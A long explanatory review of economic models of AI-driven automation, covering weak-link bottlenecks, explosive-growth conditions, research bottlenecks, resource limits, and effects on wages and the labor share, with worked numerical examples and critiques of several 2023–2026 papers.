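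Once machines can do every task, including building more machines, the number of people no longer limits output. Doubling the machines doubles output, and some of that output can be more machines. Replacing the last 5 percent of human work therefore raises output more than replacing the first 95 percent. The claim that AI will do "basically everything" omits the most important fact, which is whether any work still needs people.

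The ceiling can still be very high. If people start out spread evenly over all tasks, and everyone whose task AI takes over moves to the last 5 percent, each remaining task ends up with 20 times as many people, and output rises about 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly argues that rules or preferences reserving a large part of the economy for people would stop growth from accelerating forever. But they would be a fairly weak reason to expect little growth in the meantime, since output could rise enormously before reaching the ceiling.

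After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks that still need them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Work that improves slowly becomes relatively expensive, takes up a growing share of total spending, and eventually slows growth across the whole economy.

### What automation has done for growth since 1950

To choose numbers for the future, Jones and Tonetti first measure how much of past growth came from automation. One of their answers is zero, because the switch from a worker to a machine saves nothing by itself. A car factory replaces a welder with a robot when the robot becomes the cheaper of the two, and at that moment they cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as robots keep improving much faster than welders do.

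This leads to a simple way of splitting up the growth of TFP:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline consists of people getting better at their tasks, plus any other source of growth. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

per year. Nearly all TFP growth came from the lead of 3.6 percentage points that machines had over people. (The official statistics count better education separately, so it isn't part of the human improvement here.)

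Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had still improved as fast as they really did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would have been lost. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, and those tasks would have cost almost nothing, but the remaining tasks would have held back output. In agriculture the loss would have been 28 percent, partly because such a large share of farm income already goes to machines and other capital.

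The calculation requires data on which tasks machines did in each decade, which no official statistics provide. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

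Jones and Tonetti rightly call this measurement "heroic". When they halve the estimated pace of automation, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for almost all TFP growth. That would undo the main historical finding. An error that large seems entirely possible, since the estimates rely on guesses generated by a language model, such as how much of factory management machines did in 1957. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which will test whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct.

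The numbers also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more in the January 2026 version, and at 3 points or more across all industries in the March version. In February they told a seminar that automation explained around half of past growth, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

### Three futures that look the same for decades

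In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, new ideas improve both machines and people. Machines also take over some of the work of producing ideas, which speeds up automation further. People get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection".

They run the model at two speeds, both starting in 2020. In the slow version, machines everywhere keep the 3.6-point lead that they have had in private business. In the fast version, they have the 9.5-point lead found in the computer industry. At each speed there are three possibilities for the last human tasks:

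- Full automation: machines eventually do everything. Growth becomes explosive, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising until output in the model becomes infinite.
- Incomplete automation: about 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth speeds up for a long time, then falls toward 0.5 percent a year, and workers end up with almost all income.
- Asymptotic automation: the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never gets there. Capital's share of income stays at a little over a third while growth rises.

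At the slow speed, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. The three paths are practically identical for the next 75 years, so people living through them could not tell from GDP whether the last 3 percent of tasks would ever be automated. The difference hardly matters for a scenario that ends in 2030, like those of Korinek and colleagues, but it matters a great deal for the next century.

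At the fast speed, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In newer results from Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, growth at the fast speed reaches 13 percent by 2040.

In the fast version, growth is already 4.2 percent in 2020, and the US economy hasn't averaged that since. The time between events is therefore more useful than the dates themselves. The explosion comes about forty years after all machines start to improve like computers, so anyone who thinks that change is still to come can add forty years to their own date for it.

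The slow version depends on a narrow margin. In the asymptotic case, Jones and Tonetti summarize how strongly growth feeds on itself in one number, Φ:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / total growth

If Φ is 1 or more, growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, here 1 percent. In the slow version, Φ is 0.95 and growth settles at 19 percent a year, but only after well over a century. Putting half of ChatGPT's automation rate into the formula for Φ gives about 0.57, and long-run growth of 1.3 percent. A slightly higher automation rate would push Φ past 1. So we can't really tell from historical data measured this way whether growth will stagnate or explode in the very long run. The slow start is a more robust result because it comes mainly from the low σ.

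### When the quality of each task multiplies

So far the tasks have differed only in quantity. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and the rest of the shuttle could not make up for them, however well it was made. The economist Michael Kremer based a model of production on this in 1993. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives more everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe.

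*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models how AI affects a job made up of several tasks. Output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, and the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A worker has eight hours a day for four tasks. The quality of each task, from 0 to 1, is the hours spent on it divided by four, and the day's work is worth $1,600 times all four qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task give a quality of 0.5, so the day's work is worth $100. The firm hands one task to a machine that also does it at a quality of 0.5. The worker now has 2 hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three, which raises their quality to 0.67 and the value of the day's work to $237. A second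 machine of the same kind leaves four hours for each of the last two tasks, which raises their quality to 1 and the value of the day's work to $400.

The value of the work has quadrupled, even though neither machine is better than the worker was. The second machine also adds more than the first, $163 against $137. If each machine costs $145 a day, buying one loses money but buying two is profitable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may likewise adopt automation in bundles, and adoption can jump even though the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion about steps that AI performs one after another. In their model, it can be a mistake to assign each step separately based on whether AI or a person has the advantage there.

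The worker may gain as well. If the machines cost $100 a day each, $200 of the $400 is left over, twice what the worker's whole day was worth before. A standard exposure index would rate this job 50 percent exposed to AI, suggesting that half of it was at risk. This is why Gans and Goldfarb think such indices overstate how many people AI will displace. They would rather know which tasks limit a job's output and what workers would do with the time they save.

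Radiology fits this pattern so far. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them, with higher pay. Radiologists do more than read scans. But one occupation doesn't prove much, and the argument holds only if the worker still has something to do. If machines did all four tasks in the example perfectly, the day's work would be worth the full $1,600 and the firm would not need the worker.

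The better machines do their tasks, the more a firm loses from any mistake in the tasks people still do, because the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The bottleneck that makes a worker valuable therefore also gives the firm a large financial incentive to find a way to do without that worker.

### What the model may be missing

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) bases its first criticism on this incentive. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, and every new idea improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, so nobody can choose to work on the tasks that limit output. In reality, companies would aim their research at those tasks because improving them would be most profitable.

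The criticism is fair, but companies have always had this incentive. People built the combine harvester to do the most laborious part of farming, and the pace of automation since 1950 already reflects such efforts. Progress will be faster than the model predicts only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to overcome than they used to be. That is plausible for bottlenecks in software or paperwork, but it is less obvious what more research would do for one in dementia care.

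Coey would also add digital workers to the model as a third way to do each task, with a stock that grows as companies invest in AI. Slow growth in human labor is the main drag on economic growth in the model, and an AI that behaves like an additional employee could relieve it directly. In one sense the model already includes digital workers, since its machines are perfect substitutes for people in any task they can do, and a machine could be a computer running an AI agent. But these machines become cost-effective at one task after another, in a fixed order. A general digital worker might become cost-effective at thousands of tasks in the same year, which the model doesn't allow.

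The third criticism is that the parameters are fitted to the past. Two of them describe how much additional research spending helps produce new ideas and how much existing ideas help. Coey argues that AI could raise both, since it can search and recombine earlier work far better than a person can. (A separate set of models, including the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, covers this feedback in detail.) Jones and Tonetti's fast version is meant to allow for a break with the past, but its numbers come from the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. It therefore models what would happen if everything became like computers, and AI may differ from computers too.

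Finally, machines in the model either do a task or leave it to people; they never help people do it. If AI helped a nurse look after twice as many patients, productivity would rise in a bottleneck task without any automation. This matters most if some tasks always need people, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people improve. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, long-run growth would also rise to 3 percent. Jones and Tonetti's 0.5 percent comes from a period when such tools were rare, and it is probably the assumption AI could most easily overturn.

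Coey was writing about the January draft, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey also admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. None of the four criticisms is quantified. They are good reasons to distrust the model's dates, but not the weak-link formula.

### How long the last human tasks might last

As Cunningham points out, an economy with a human bottleneck hasn't reached AGI yet, so neither the 19 percent nor even the 3.6-fold gain is evidence against claims about the economy after AGI.

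But AGI may take a long time to arrive, and what happens until then depends on the weak links. Jones argues that growth speeds up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so most of the gains come late. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19 percent of the tasks in private business in 2023. If machines keep taking over 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, the human share will fall to 5 percent around 2100. At the computer industry's pace of 4.2 percent, it would reach 5 percent around 2055.

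The blog Bayesian Investor rejects this kind of extrapolation, arguing that AI became a general learner about ten years ago and that the data Jones and Tonetti use end too early to show it. On this view, the remaining tasks will be automated at roughly the same time, once robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person, which the blog expects around 2030. Energy and other physical limits, rather than human labor, would then constrain growth, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and automated tasks would stop mattering. The blog predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation.

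Much of this disagreement is about whether human tasks disappear one by one or all at once. AI has quickly overtaken people on cognitive tests, which supports the second view. The blog extends that trend to physical work, where the evidence is much thinner. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005. But driving is one narrow skill, and engineers had no general-purpose AI for most of that time, so this example is an imperfect guide too.

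Even if machines eventually take over every task, the last tasks may take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data, where automation produces data that make further automation possible. The economy in the model can reach full automation in the long run, but the human share of tasks always shrinks slowly toward the end, following a power law. In the simplest power law, a share of 10 percent after 10 years falls to 5 percent after 20 years and to 1 percent only after 100. Growth can still become explosive when the economy keeps investing in more machines, even though some tasks always remain for people.

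## Model an economy where AI can do all work

If machines can do every task, an economy can build more workers, so its growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, last revised September 2025) reviews the models economists use for this case.

### When machines can build machines

In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Take the imaginary economy of the first section, where 100 workers and 100 machines make 100 units of output. Suppose it invests a fifth of its output in new machines every year, while 5 percent of the existing machines wear out. Output climbs to about 252 units and then stops growing. By then each worker has about ten machines, and all the investment goes into replacing the ones that wear out. Further growth has to come from more workers or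 better technology. The workforce grows slowly, and technology has raised what each worker can do by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

Now suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. The simplest formula for this is

Y = A × K + B × L

where each of K machines produces A units and each of L workers produces B units. If we count output in machines, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The thousandth machine adds as much as the first, because it doesn't need a worker to operate it.

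The growth rate follows in three steps:

1. Once machines greatly outnumber workers, output is roughly A × K.
2. If the economy invests a share s of its output, it gains s × A × K machines a year. If a fraction d of machines wear out, it loses d × K.
3. Dividing the net gain by K gives the growth rate of the machines, and therefore of output:

Growth = s × A − d

The size of the workforce has dropped out. With a tenth of the machines wearing out each year, annual growth is as follows:

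| Machines built per machine per year (A) | Invest 20% of output | Invest 40% | Invest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 110% |

A $100,000 robot that does $50,000 worth of work a year has an A of 0.5. The price has to include the robot's share of the factories, mines and power plants it needs, and that share could easily cost more than the robot itself. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth unless A is very low or people save almost nothing. That is fair, but the top left of the table shows that full replacement of labor alone doesn't guarantee fast growth. Nobody knows A for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

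If A keeps improving, growth speeds up every year. The number of robots might double one year and triple the next. Output is still finite at every date, so this isn't explosive growth in the strict sense. With standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, Trammell and Korinek find that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration, even as people become very rich.

Robots that start out expensive would delay full automation but not prevent it. Ordinary technological progress raises wages, so even a very expensive robot eventually becomes cheaper than a person, without any breakthrough in the cost of robots.

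Consumption can also grow more slowly than the number of machines. Suppose machines can build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people, who receive a constant 60 percent of the income from those goods. If the number of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by about 12 percent a year.

### A hundred million AI workers

Cunningham starts with 100 million AI workers, all in the United States, and doubles their number every year. The production function is Cobb–Douglas with a labor share of two thirds. Cunningham writes in the draft that doubling labor raises GDP by a third, which is too low. With capital fixed, doubling labor multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59 percent.

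At first, total labor grows more slowly than the number of AI workers because the country also has about 170 million human workers. When the number of AI workers goes from 100 to 200 million, total labor goes from 270 to 370 million, a rise of 37 percent. The next table includes the human workers. It also assumes that the economy starts with capital worth three years of output, invests 20 percent of output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and makes no technological progress.

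| Years after the AI workers arrive | AI workers | Output (before AI = 1) | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 1.7 | 25% |
| 2 | 400 million | 2.3 | 36% |
| 3 | 800 million | 3.4 | 47% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 8.7 | 64% |
| 10 | 102 billion | 168 | 90% |

Cunningham's conclusion still holds after the correction. Growth passes 30 percent in the second year, but takes about a decade to approach a doubling every year because buildings and equipment have to catch up with the labor.

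Almost everything here depends on the assumed yearly doubling. That rate resembles recent experience. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But reaching the last row of the table would take 102 billion of today's high-end chips. At about a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would use roughly five times as much power as humanity now gets from all sources. More efficient chips would use less, but people would still have to build an enormous number of power plants in ten years.

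### How long slow adoption could hide it

In Cunningham's example of slow adoption, with a 20-year half-life, output more than doubles in five years. If potential output instead follows a path like the one in the table, and investment comes only from what the economy actually produces, output rises 48 percent in five years. Growth is 2 percent in the first year and 7 percent in the third, and it passes 30 percent in the seventh. Slow adoption would hide AGI in the growth statistics for perhaps two or three years.

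This still assumes that industries using AI can make up for those that don't. Suppose instead that the half-life applies to industries, so that half of them have switched to AI after 20 years, and that σ between industries is 0.5. The industries that haven't switched are weak links, and the formula from the previous section applies. Even if the industries that have switched could produce unlimited amounts for free, total output would only double in 20 years, which is growth of 3.5 percent a year. If everyone AI displaced moved to the remaining industries and did the work there equally well, growth would be about 7 percent a year.

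Even with AGI, slow adoption in some industries can hold growth far below 30 percent for decades if nothing can replace what those industries make. Competition from new companies run by AI would probably remove many of these bottlenecks, but not where the law keeps such companies out, as it might in medicine or construction.

### When AI also does the research

Better technology has played little part so far. Trammell and Korinek describe research with a standard formula:

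Growth rate of technology = constant × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is now the level of technology and R is the amount of research. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because researchers can't divide the work perfectly.

When people do all the research, technology grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about one third for the US economy. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology can improve by only about 0.33 percent a year in the long run, so a slowly growing workforce limits economic growth.

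Automating research but not production changes surprisingly little in the long run. With the same λ/β and 1 percent population growth, progress rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Progress could surge first, however. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Trammell and Korinek add that this surge might produce the robots needed to automate everything else.

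With production automated too, each improvement in technology also pays for more research. Write α for capital's share of income from production, and suppose that technology improves by 1 percent:

1. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it until both output and capital are 1/(1−α) percent higher.
2. With that much more capital available for research, progress speeds up by λ/(1−α) percent.
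3. New ideas are harder to find, which slows progress by β percent.

Growth is explosive if the gain exceeds the loss:

λ/(1−α) > β

If λ/β is one third, α has to exceed two thirds, and today α is about 0.4. When machines do all production work, α approaches 1 and the left side becomes very large, so the condition holds no matter how quickly ideas become harder to find.

### A singularity within six years

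In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues extend this condition to an economy with several research sectors that improve one another's productivity. They distinguish two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI helps develop better software and chips, which provide more and better AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

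Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, give an intuitive version of the condition: every dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the long-run growth rate doubles when that share reaches 8 percent, and growth becomes explosive above a threshold of 13 percent. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

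The simpler condition above helps to explain why 13 percent is enough. Suppose AI does a fraction f of all tasks, both in production and in research, and labor's share was originally 60 percent. Growth is then explosive if

f × λ/β > 0.6 × (1 − f)

With Bloom's economy-wide λ/β of one third, f has to exceed 64 percent. With a λ/β of 5, the figure Trammell and Korinek derive for computer chips, 11 percent is enough. The low threshold therefore seems to depend mostly on how productive chip and software research has been. Trammell and Korinek warn that the figure of 5 holds only if chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries. Chipmakers have relied heavily on advances in optics and chemistry, so the true figure is probably lower.

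In the best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation leaves out weak links because it uses Cobb–Douglas, where σ is 1. This omission matters a great deal because people still do 95 percent of the work outside software. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are important and call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. They also show that growth can still be explosive with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, although just above the threshold for explosive growth, output could take many decades to become infinite.

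Software research is where the loop could start without new factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives 65 percent for the chip technology loop and 80 percent for the chip production loop. These figures are judgments, and they aren't independent of Davidson's paper, since Davidson works at Forethought.

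Several papers from the autumn of 2026 examine what could stop the software loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies the compute that researchers need for experiments and the supply of training data as possible limits. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress feeds on itself only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one. The time it takes to develop each new AI system limits the speed of this process, and the growing difficulty of research can end it.

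*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to counting AI researchers as if they were interchangeable. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, which is hard to believe. Running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may do little, so it matters whether the feedback loop produces better researchers or only more of them.

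### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, is the main source for the view that research has weak links of its own. (Charles Jones wrote the weak-link model of production in the previous section.) A laboratory in this model has a fixed budget and spends it on many research tasks, each of which goes to people or machines. With σ at 0.5, making some tasks infinitely productive speeds up progress by

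Multiple = (1/r)²

where r is the share of the budget that used to go to all the other tasks. The square appears because the laboratory can move money to the tasks that still hold it back.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If all of those things became infinitely productive, r would be two thirds and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of them, because the rest are telescopes, buildings and materials, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Automating researchers' own tasks has a much larger effect. If machines are infinitely good at everything they do, progress is 4 times as fast when they take over a quarter of those tasks and 225 times as fast when they take over 90 percent. A tenfold acceleration requires them to take over about half, no matter how capable they are.

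These results mostly concern AI that falls short of AGI. The same formula applies to AGI if AI does everything researchers do, at no cost, while every other input stays as expensive as before. Then r is one third and progress is 9 times as fast.

Ben Jones takes equipment prices as given, which is reasonable while research is only about 3 percent of the economy. If robots could build telescopes and laboratories, those would become cheaper too, and r would shrink. But a five-year trial would still take five years. Trammell and Korinek discuss a related case where experiments must be done one after another, which limits the speed of progress no matter how many researchers there are. Under AGI, these time constraints are the strongest part of the bottleneck argument.

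The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Ben Jones, who estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They compared teams of people with different abilities, so the estimate may not carry over to the division of work between people and AI. Jones also points out that fast computers haven't made economists understand the economy millions of times better.

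Fast progress in only some fields would run into the weak links in production as well. Ben Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

There may also be too little incentive to do the research. A company that invents a better process profits only until someone invents a better one. If AI produced a better process every week, each would earn money for about a week, and investors might not fund the next one. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which this keeps growth from accelerating even though explosive growth is technologically possible. Patents, prizes or public funding might solve the problem, so it is probably a weaker obstacle than the time experiments take.

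### Why Restrepo finds no explosion

In Restrepo's model of an economy with full AGI, output grows at the same rate as compute once AI does all the work that growth depends on. When AI also does the science, the growth of compute determines the pace of technological progress. Growth could continue even with a shrinking population, but its rate doesn't keep rising, so there is no singularity.

The main reason appears to be that Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute as given. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a richer economy builds more machines, which make it richer still. In Restrepo's, a richer economy doesn't get compute any faster, so there is no such loop. This assumption makes the model much simpler and lets Restrepo study what people would earn without first predicting the future of the chip industry, but it isn't evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

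Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, criticize the assumption that compute will keep growing as it has. The performance of ordinary processors rose by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

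Most of the improvement in language models over that period came from spending more on compute, and that spending can't keep growing at the same pace indefinitely. US spending on information processing equipment is a little under 2 percent of GDP. If it doubled every year and GDP stayed the same, it would reach half of GDP in less than five years. From then on, compute could grow only as fast as the economy and the efficiency of chips allowed. Cunningham's yearly doubling would therefore require chips, or the robots that make them, to become much cheaper.

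In their October 2025 reply, Thompson and colleagues cited the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, then 16 percent, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more compute and that AGI could be greatly delayed. AI has since nearly solved that test, which weakens this argument. Their more general point, that AI may be able to do a task long before it is cheap enough to use, doesn't depend on the test.

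The four analyses differ mainly in what they allow to grow:

| Analysis | What AI takes over | Assumption behind the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | All production and research | Extra output buys more machines | Explosive growth, until natural resources run short |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software research and 5% of other work | σ is 1, and chip and software research stay very productive | Singularity within six years |
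| Ben Jones | Part of research | σ is about 0.5, and other inputs stay expensive | Progress speeds up by a limited multiple |
| Restrepo | All work | Compute grows at a rate set outside the model | Output grows as fast as compute |

### Energy, land and materials

Machines can make more machines, but they can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor to the model with automated production. If natural resources always receive the same share of income, long-run growth is

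Growth = TFP growth / resource share

They put the resource share below 5 percent. At a share of 5 percent, with TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, as in US business since 1950, the economy would grow at 24 percent a year. Growth would be 12 percent a year if the share were 10 percent, and 6 percent if it were 20 percent. With the same TFP growth, an economy like today's, where people do most of the work, would grow at about 1.8 percent a year.

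The share of income going to resources could well rise. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and everything else is below 1, that share grows as machines multiply, and resources eventually limit growth. Estimates of this σ tend to be low over short periods and higher over long ones, because redesigning products and finding substitutes takes years. Very fast growth would leave less time for that, so resource limits might bind sooner than the history of slow growth suggests.

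People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would reach the ultimate limit, using all of that sunlight, in nearly 300 years. At 30 percent a year, it would take about 32 years, and if output doubled every year, it would take 12. The infinite output in these models therefore can't be taken literally, though energy limits don't rule out a few decades of extraordinary growth.

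Materials are a less serious obstacle in the long run. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which human-like work cannot easily produce. Trammell and Korinek argue that these elements are present at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the real constraint is the energy needed to extract them. But opening a mine or building a power plant takes years today, and neither analysis estimates how much of that time AGI would save.

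### The argument over 30 percent a year

Much of the published debate uses growth of 30 percent a year as its threshold, because that is about ten times the world economy's current rate. The Industrial Revolution raised growth by a similar factor, so such an acceleration would have a precedent.

The optimists also have a more specific argument, based on a longer history. For most of human existence, more people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. The economist Michael Kremer used this loop in 1993 to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if societies spent their additional income on more AI workers. Davidson made this argument in 2021. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson put the probability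 that growth would reach 30 percent by 2100 at more than 30 percent.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* replies that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. This is good evidence about technologies that do some of the work, but much weaker evidence about a technology that does all of it, because the workforce limited growth in each of those cases.

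Cunningham summarizes three reasons to expect slower growth that the economist Matt Clancy gave in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Automation would proceed slowly from task to task, experiments would take time, and regulation would be an obstacle. The first is a doubt that AGI will arrive soon, while the other two would still apply after it arrived. In their review of the arguments that same year, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were especially unsure about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

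In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and others at the research group Epoch AI published a model called GATE. In it, spending on compute increases automation, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more compute. Restrepo leaves out this feedback loop. Trammell and Korinek discuss GATE together with the scenario *AI 2027*. Both models predict that AI could take over nearly all research and development within several years, leading to rapid growth, though Trammell and Korinek call some elements of the models speculative.

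Economic data showed no sign of an approaching growth explosion as of 2025. William Nordhaus had earlier proposed several tests for one, such as whether growth is rising and whether computers are taking a rapidly growing share of investment. The data did not meet these tests, and an update to 2025 by Trammell or Korinek found the same. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign of machines beginning to multiply by themselves. This is fairly good evidence that growth driven by robots building robots had not begun, but weak evidence about an explosion that starts in AI research, because that could advance far inside a few companies before it affected GDP.

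## Work out wages and labor's share of income

As in the first section's example with σ = 2, the wage can rise while the labor share falls. Employment can move separately from both, so an analysis has to report all three. Here are three ways AI might change an imaginary economy of 100 people:

| Case | Output | Labor share | People working | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 100 | 0.60 |
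| Enormous growth | 10,000 | 1.2% | 100 | 1.20 |
| Cheap machines, modest growth | 200 | 15% | 100 | 0.30 |
| A few well-paid jobs | 1,000 | 5% | 20 | 2.50 |

If growth is enormous, wages double while labor's share of income falls almost to zero. In the last case, wages are higher still, but 80 people need some other income.

Most of the models below assume that wages fall as far as needed to keep everyone employed, so they can't predict unemployment. Suppose robots push the going rate for warehouse work down to $4 an hour. If the legal minimum is $7.25, warehouses will stop hiring people, and the statistics will show lost jobs instead of low pay. People might also stop working because they can live comfortably on dividends. And even if AI does 99 percent of all work, people won't necessarily lose their jobs, because the total amount of work could grow a hundredfold.

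The US labor share has already fallen, from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline since 1954 accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth, because output rose more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. They expect further automation to raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied. These estimates are shaky because the formula behind them uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the result and could even reverse it. Autor and Kausik also warn that their reasoning fails if the labor share falls because firms gain market power, in which case wages would probably fall too.

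### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank the tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the tasks that need the least compute first. New jobs don't add tasks to the list, because they only combine old tasks in new ways. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it.

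Suppose a machine does a task exactly as well as a worker, σ is 0.5, and machines can do a share f of all tasks. While labor is scarce, output is

Y = 1 / (f²/K + (1 − f)²/L)

and the wage is (Y × (1 − f) / L)². With ten machines for every worker, this gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
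| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises the wage at first, because machines are plentiful and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Later it lowers the wage by crowding workers into too few tasks. Once machines can do more than 91 percent of tasks, some people have to go back to tasks that machines can also do, and from then on every worker earns the same as a machine. Korinek and Suh call this a collapse, although the wage doesn't fall to zero. With the parameters in their simulations, it ends up nearly two thirds below where it started.

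More machines can prevent the collapse as long as some tasks still need people. With 100 machines per worker, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 31 instead of 1.2. Wages therefore depend on whether investment makes labor scarce relative to machines faster than automation removes the tasks that need people. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 regardless of how many machines there are per worker.

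So it matters a great deal whether the list of tasks ever ends. In one version of the model it doesn't, and machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. The parameters from the simulations imply the following for the long run:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
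| 12% | 12% | 0% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse | 0% |

At 12 percent, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages by 12 percent, so wages rise forever while the labor share falls to zero. (Korinek and Suh write that the labor share goes to one here, which can't be right if wages grow more slowly than output.)

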